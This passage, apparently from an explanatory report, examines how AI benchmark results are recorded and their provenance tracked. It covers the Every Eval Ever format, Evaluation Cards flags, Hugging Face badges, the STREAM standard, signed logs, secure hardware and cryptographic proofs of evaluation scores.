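| `model_info` | the model and how the tester ran it | Kimi K2 Thinking, run with a program called SGLang |
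| `source_data` | where the questions came from | a copy of GPQA Diamond on Hugging Face |
| `metric_config` | what the score means | accuracy from 0 to 1, higher is better |
| `score_details` | the score | 0.8434 |
| `evaluation_timestamp` | when the test ran | 18 April 2026 |

Further fields can hold the temperature, the length limit and other settings, and a link to a second file with every question and answer.

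Readers can check a little of this. The full score in the file is 0.843434…, which is exactly 167 correct answers out of 198, so it fits the size of the benchmark. The file also names a copy of the questions uploaded under the account reasoningMIA, while the benchmark's description links to a different account. If the uploader had lost or altered a question, a reader could use this field to start tracing the error.

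The field `source_type`, inside `source_metadata`, has two possible values. Contributors use `evaluation_run` for results from a test that someone ran locally, usually converted from its logs, and `documentation` for results they took from a paper or leaderboard. `documentation` describes only how the contributor got the number, so it doesn't show whether the publisher ran the test. For example, Stanford researchers tested GPT-4o with their own HELM software, but the record of that test has the type `documentation` because the contributor took the scores from Stanford's leaderboard.

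The neighbouring field `evaluator_relationship` records the evaluator's relationship to the model's developer as `first_party`, `third_party`, `collaborative` or `other`. It does not cover the evaluator's relationship to the benchmark's owner. In the dispute over o3, OpenAI's FrontierMath score would be `first_party` and Epoch AI's `third_party`, and neither label would show that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark.

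Contributors noted these limits in comments that the EvalEval Coalition collected for a review of the format. One person asked why the field doesn't cover the dataset's creators. Another suggested replacing the label with the names of the evaluator, the dataset's creator, the model's creator and the contributor. Software could then work out the relationships by comparing names, though the commenter noted that people spell names inconsistently. The review's summary, from around July 2026, listed 79 open comments and no resolved ones.

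### How often contributors fill in the fields

Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each field contained information, averaged across the 31 source formats in the database:

| Field | Average fill rate |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the benchmark or its repository | 96% |
| Identifier for the metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the score | 30% |
| Hosting service | 27% |
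| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum output length | 23% |
| Number of parameters in the model | 3% |
| Model's licence | 3% |

The average gives every format equal weight, so a source with a few dozen well-documented runs counts as much as alphaXiv with more than 160,000. The hosting service is missing or "unknown" for about 99% of runs. Some of those gaps are legitimate, because a tester who runs a model locally should name the software in a different field.

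The designers accepted partial records because a stricter format would have excluded most existing results, and because readers can at least see what is missing from a partial record.

### Corrections to records that never change

A record in the database is supposed to stay unchanged once the maintainers accept it, so that researchers can repeat any analysis that used it. To fix a small mistake, a contributor adds a new record. The old one gets a `superseded_by` field with the new record's identifier, and the new one gets a `preceded_by` field pointing back. If the underlying data was faulty, the maintainers mark the record as retracted and give a short reason, but do not delete it. When people disagree about a record that is not clearly wrong, the maintainers can mark it as disputed and link to the discussion.

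This arrangement would have helped with the Iraqi major whose original report never carried the warning about him, because the warning and the report would have been in one place. However, Batzner and colleagues present it as a proposal and say that no disputes had arisen by May 2026. Adding a field to an old record also changes that record. Version 0.2.2 of the format rejects top-level fields that are not on its list, and neither of the two linking fields is on it. Maintainers would have to put them in a free-form section called `additional_details` or extend the format.

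### Whether a copy links to its original

Neither Every Eval Ever nor Evaluation Cards, the website built on it, has a standard field that links a copied result to the original. The `superseded_by` and `preceded_by` links connect two versions of one record. The link in `source_data` leads to the questions or the leaderboard where the contributor found the score. Contributors could put the original's address in `additional_details`, but software cannot count origins reliably if each contributor records it differently.

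The EvalEval Coalition promises that every number on Evaluation Cards leads to a specific document, such as a paper or model card. This helps if the document is the original report, but the citation may lead only to an aggregator if a contributor took the score from there.

The gap would be fairly easy to close. Every record already has a unique identifier, so a field called, say, `derived_from` could hold the identifier of the earlier record. Each result should have its own field, rather than one for the whole file, because an aggregator's file for one model can contain scores from many origins.

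Without such a link, Evaluation Cards has to infer provenance from labels and counts. For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, Reuel and colleagues set a first-party flag to 1 if every record is labelled `first_party`, and to 0 otherwise. Their multi-party flag depends only on the number of records, and is 1 if there is more than one.

The site also displays risks associated with the benchmark, which it takes from automatically written descriptions. These do not affect the flags.

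Suppose the laboratory in the six-page example had never tested the model, leaving only the developer's two pages and the news report and comparison site that copied them. With four records, the multi-party flag would be 1. If whoever added the news report and the comparison site labelled them `third_party`, the first-party flag would be 0. A reader would see a score with several reports, some from outsiders, although only the developer had run a test.

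Mislabelled copies can also hide a disagreement. The formula for divergence between parties averages the scores that share a label. With the laboratory back in the example, the developer's 82% and the laboratory's 74% are 8 points apart, more than the 5 points needed for a flag. But if all four outside pages are labelled `third_party`, their average is 78%, because two of them repeat the developer's 82%. The difference is then 4 points, which is too small for a flag.

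### Posting results to Hugging Face

Contributors can also post their results to Hugging Face, where more people will see them. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a converter that does this for four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, GSM8K and HLE. It turns each record into a short file for the model's repository and checks the model's main page and pending submissions for existing scores. It marks each score as already present, in conflict with another score, or ready to post, and posts the batch only after the contributor approves it.

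The short file requires only the benchmark, the task and the score. The converter adds the date and a link to the full record, but its list of matched fields does not include the settings or the evaluator's relationship to the developer. A reader on Hugging Face therefore has to follow the link to learn who ran the test.

Badges supply some of that information. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, a "community" badge means that someone submitted the score and the model's author has not yet merged it into the main files. An outsider's score therefore loses its badge when the author merges it, which makes it easier to mistake for the author's own. A "source" badge means only that the score has a link to logs or some other source.

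The EvalEval Coalition separately gives a "verified" checkmark to results that an organisation submits through its own Hugging Face account. The checkmark confirms who sent the results, so a developer could earn it for results it reports about its own model.

### A standard for written reports

Records like these suit software and large comparisons, but a regulator reading about a model's ability to help make weapons also needs an explanation. In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a reporting standard for this purpose, STREAM, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its first version covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Developers who follow the standard explain what danger a test relates to, how they scored it, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, how people did on the same tasks, and how the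 results affected their decisions. STREAM includes a three-page template and examples of good answers.

Such detail can expose weaknesses like the one METR found in Anthropic's staff survey. Even a complete STREAM report is still a self-report. Reuel and colleagues say STREAM covers part of what a reporting framework should include but lacks a format for the data from individual runs. A developer could use STREAM alongside such a format and put each run's identifier in the report.

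### Shared logs and signatures

Some kinds of evidence require less trust in the tester. The simplest is a shared log of individual questions, answers and scores. Batzner and colleagues tested this approach by rerunning three older models on 14 HELM benchmarks and comparing each scored answer with Stanford's published log.

Of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, 39 could be compared. The other three were all on a benchmark about whether two product listings describe the same item. Both sides had 1,000 examples with the same numbering, but none of the questions matched because a software update had changed the order of the rows before the random selection. On another benchmark, the official answers from the Pythia model were all blank because the model had started each answer with a line break, which the software treated as the end of the answer. Someone who saw only the total scores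 could have blamed the model in both cases.

Shared logs have limits too. The researchers had to go back to HELM's original files and code to find out why Pythia's answers were blank, because the shared format recorded the blank answers but not their cause. A dishonest tester could also invent a log. And publishing the questions makes it easier to train future models on them.

A digital signature makes tampering detectable. The tester runs the record through a function that produces a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single character. The tester then signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Every Eval Ever can store a hash of the answer file, but a hash without a signature mainly catches accidental changes, since anyone who alters the file can calculate a new hash. A valid signature shows that the holder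 of the key issued the record and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the score is correct.

Hugging Face's "verified" badge gives more assurance than a tester's signature. To earn it, a score must come with a valid token showing that the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service using the Inspect AI testing software. Readers then rely on Hugging Face, rather than the person who submitted the score, for the claim that the test took place.

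### Secure hardware and cryptographic proof

A developer may not want to share its model's weights with an auditor, who may not want to share the test questions. Some processors have a protected area into which both sides can load these files. The test runs there, and the processor signs a statement of which program ran on which files. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in 2025, described in *Attestable Audits*, that ran benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 this way.

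Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips slowed most typical queries by less than 7%. But readers have to trust the chip's maker and its defences. In October 2025, researchers showed that an attack called TEE.fail could extract the secret signing keys from a protected server using equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has if the audit takes place in its own data centre.

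Cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) describes a method in which the developer first publishes a code, called a commitment, that commits the developer to specific model weights without revealing them. The developer then runs the public test questions through the model and produces a mathematical proof that those weights gave the stated score. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

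Producing the proofs is slow. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proving the 198 answers on GPQA Diamond would take about two days. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, each answer from a model as large as Ergo would take about 21 hours. Newer methods may be faster, and an auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample of answers. Agents are harder to cover, because much of what affects their scores happens in tools and websites outside the model.

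| Evidence | What it can establish | What readers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Shared log | the score follows from the recorded answers | that the log is genuine |
| Signed record | the key's holder issued it and nobody has altered it | the signer's honesty |
| Test in secure hardware | a particular program ran on particular files | the chip's maker and the machine's physical security |
| Cryptographic proof | the committed weights produced the score | the proof software, and that customers get the same weights |

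None of this shows that the test was valid. A perfect proof of OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3 would have shown only how many of the model's answers matched a flawed answer key. A proof also would not reveal whether questions had leaked, or how many other versions the developer had tested before choosing one to publish.

### Objections and the designers' replies

Good records take work, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that people have rarely adopted earlier forms and checklists for documenting evaluations. They instead collect what testers already produce, using converters that read the logs of three widely used testing programs. Evaluation Cards can rebuild its whole collection in under 20 minutes on a machine with four virtual processors. By comparison, Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the roughly 230,000 test runs in the database would cost $221,000 with a mid-priced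 model and $368,000 with an expensive one. Those estimates assume 20-token answers. With 2,000-token answers, the higher figure would be about $18.6 million.

Finding where old scores came from is the hard part. Someone copying a score today knows its source and can add a link in seconds. Two years later, a researcher may be unable to find that source.

Even if taking part is easy, companies still need a reason to do it. Evaluation Cards has an optional field for whether a benchmark or model is still maintained, and the census found it filled in for 0.0% of benchmarks. The designers hope that visible gaps will create pressure. When the settings are missing, the site's summary view shows the message "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." In IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, Batzner argued that reporting practices change once a community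 sets a new standard. One early adopter outside the group is Drupal, an open-source web publishing project, whose developers chose the format for their own AI tests in *Cross-project result envelope tracking*. But they do not have a flagship model to sell, so their choice is weak evidence about what AI companies will do.

Pressure to fill in fields can also backfire. Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a complete record as if it were evidence of a good test. They decided against grades and pass marks for this reason, but concede that they cannot fully prevent the misreading.

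Some testers have to keep their questions private to stop developers from training on them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to document their methods but withhold details that could enable misuse or undermine the test. Every Eval Ever accepts private datasets and does not require individual answers.

Hashes could help here, because two testers could compare hashes of their questions without revealing the questions. The format already has a hash for each question, but it is computed from the prompt and the reference answer together. Two testers who worded their prompts differently for the same question would get different hashes and could wrongly conclude that their tests had nothing in common. A hash of the question alone would be better for finding shared weaknesses. Neither kind of hash protects a question that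 an outsider can guess, since the outsider can hash the guess and compare.

False declarations are harder to deal with. Reuel and colleagues say the main limitation of their provenance signal is that the relationship is self-reported. The software checks the structure of new records, so a false label in the right format would pass. The designers rely on other people to notice and object, and maintainers do not decide which of two methodologically valid runs is correct. Signatures would at least tie a false label to whoever signed it. Deriving the label from names, as proposed, would also remove some opportunities to lie, because a contributor would have to misstate who ran the test.

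AI tools introduce mistakes of their own. Reuel and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 sort 635 benchmarks into categories from their names alone. It put JudgeBench, which tests AI models as judges of other models' answers, under law, and LLM Stats, a comparison site, under mathematics and knowledge. After reviewing the full list, the researchers changed 17 categories, or just under 3%. They also use benchmark descriptions written by another AI system. That system's makers check the descriptions for accuracy but not for completeness, so a description can pass while leaving out the most important limitation.

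The rule-based software that matches names makes more consequential errors. It correctly matched 98.3% of model names, 86.7% of metric names and 77.4% of benchmark names. If those errors were independent and every name were equally common, about 66% of results would have all three names right. The true share is probably higher, because a few well-known benchmarks account for many of the results and are easier to match.

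The designers keep the original wording beside each matched name, so anyone who finds a mistake can trace and undo it. They also have people review names that the software cannot match. Wrong matches that the software makes with high confidence skip this review, so they can be corrected only if someone notices them.
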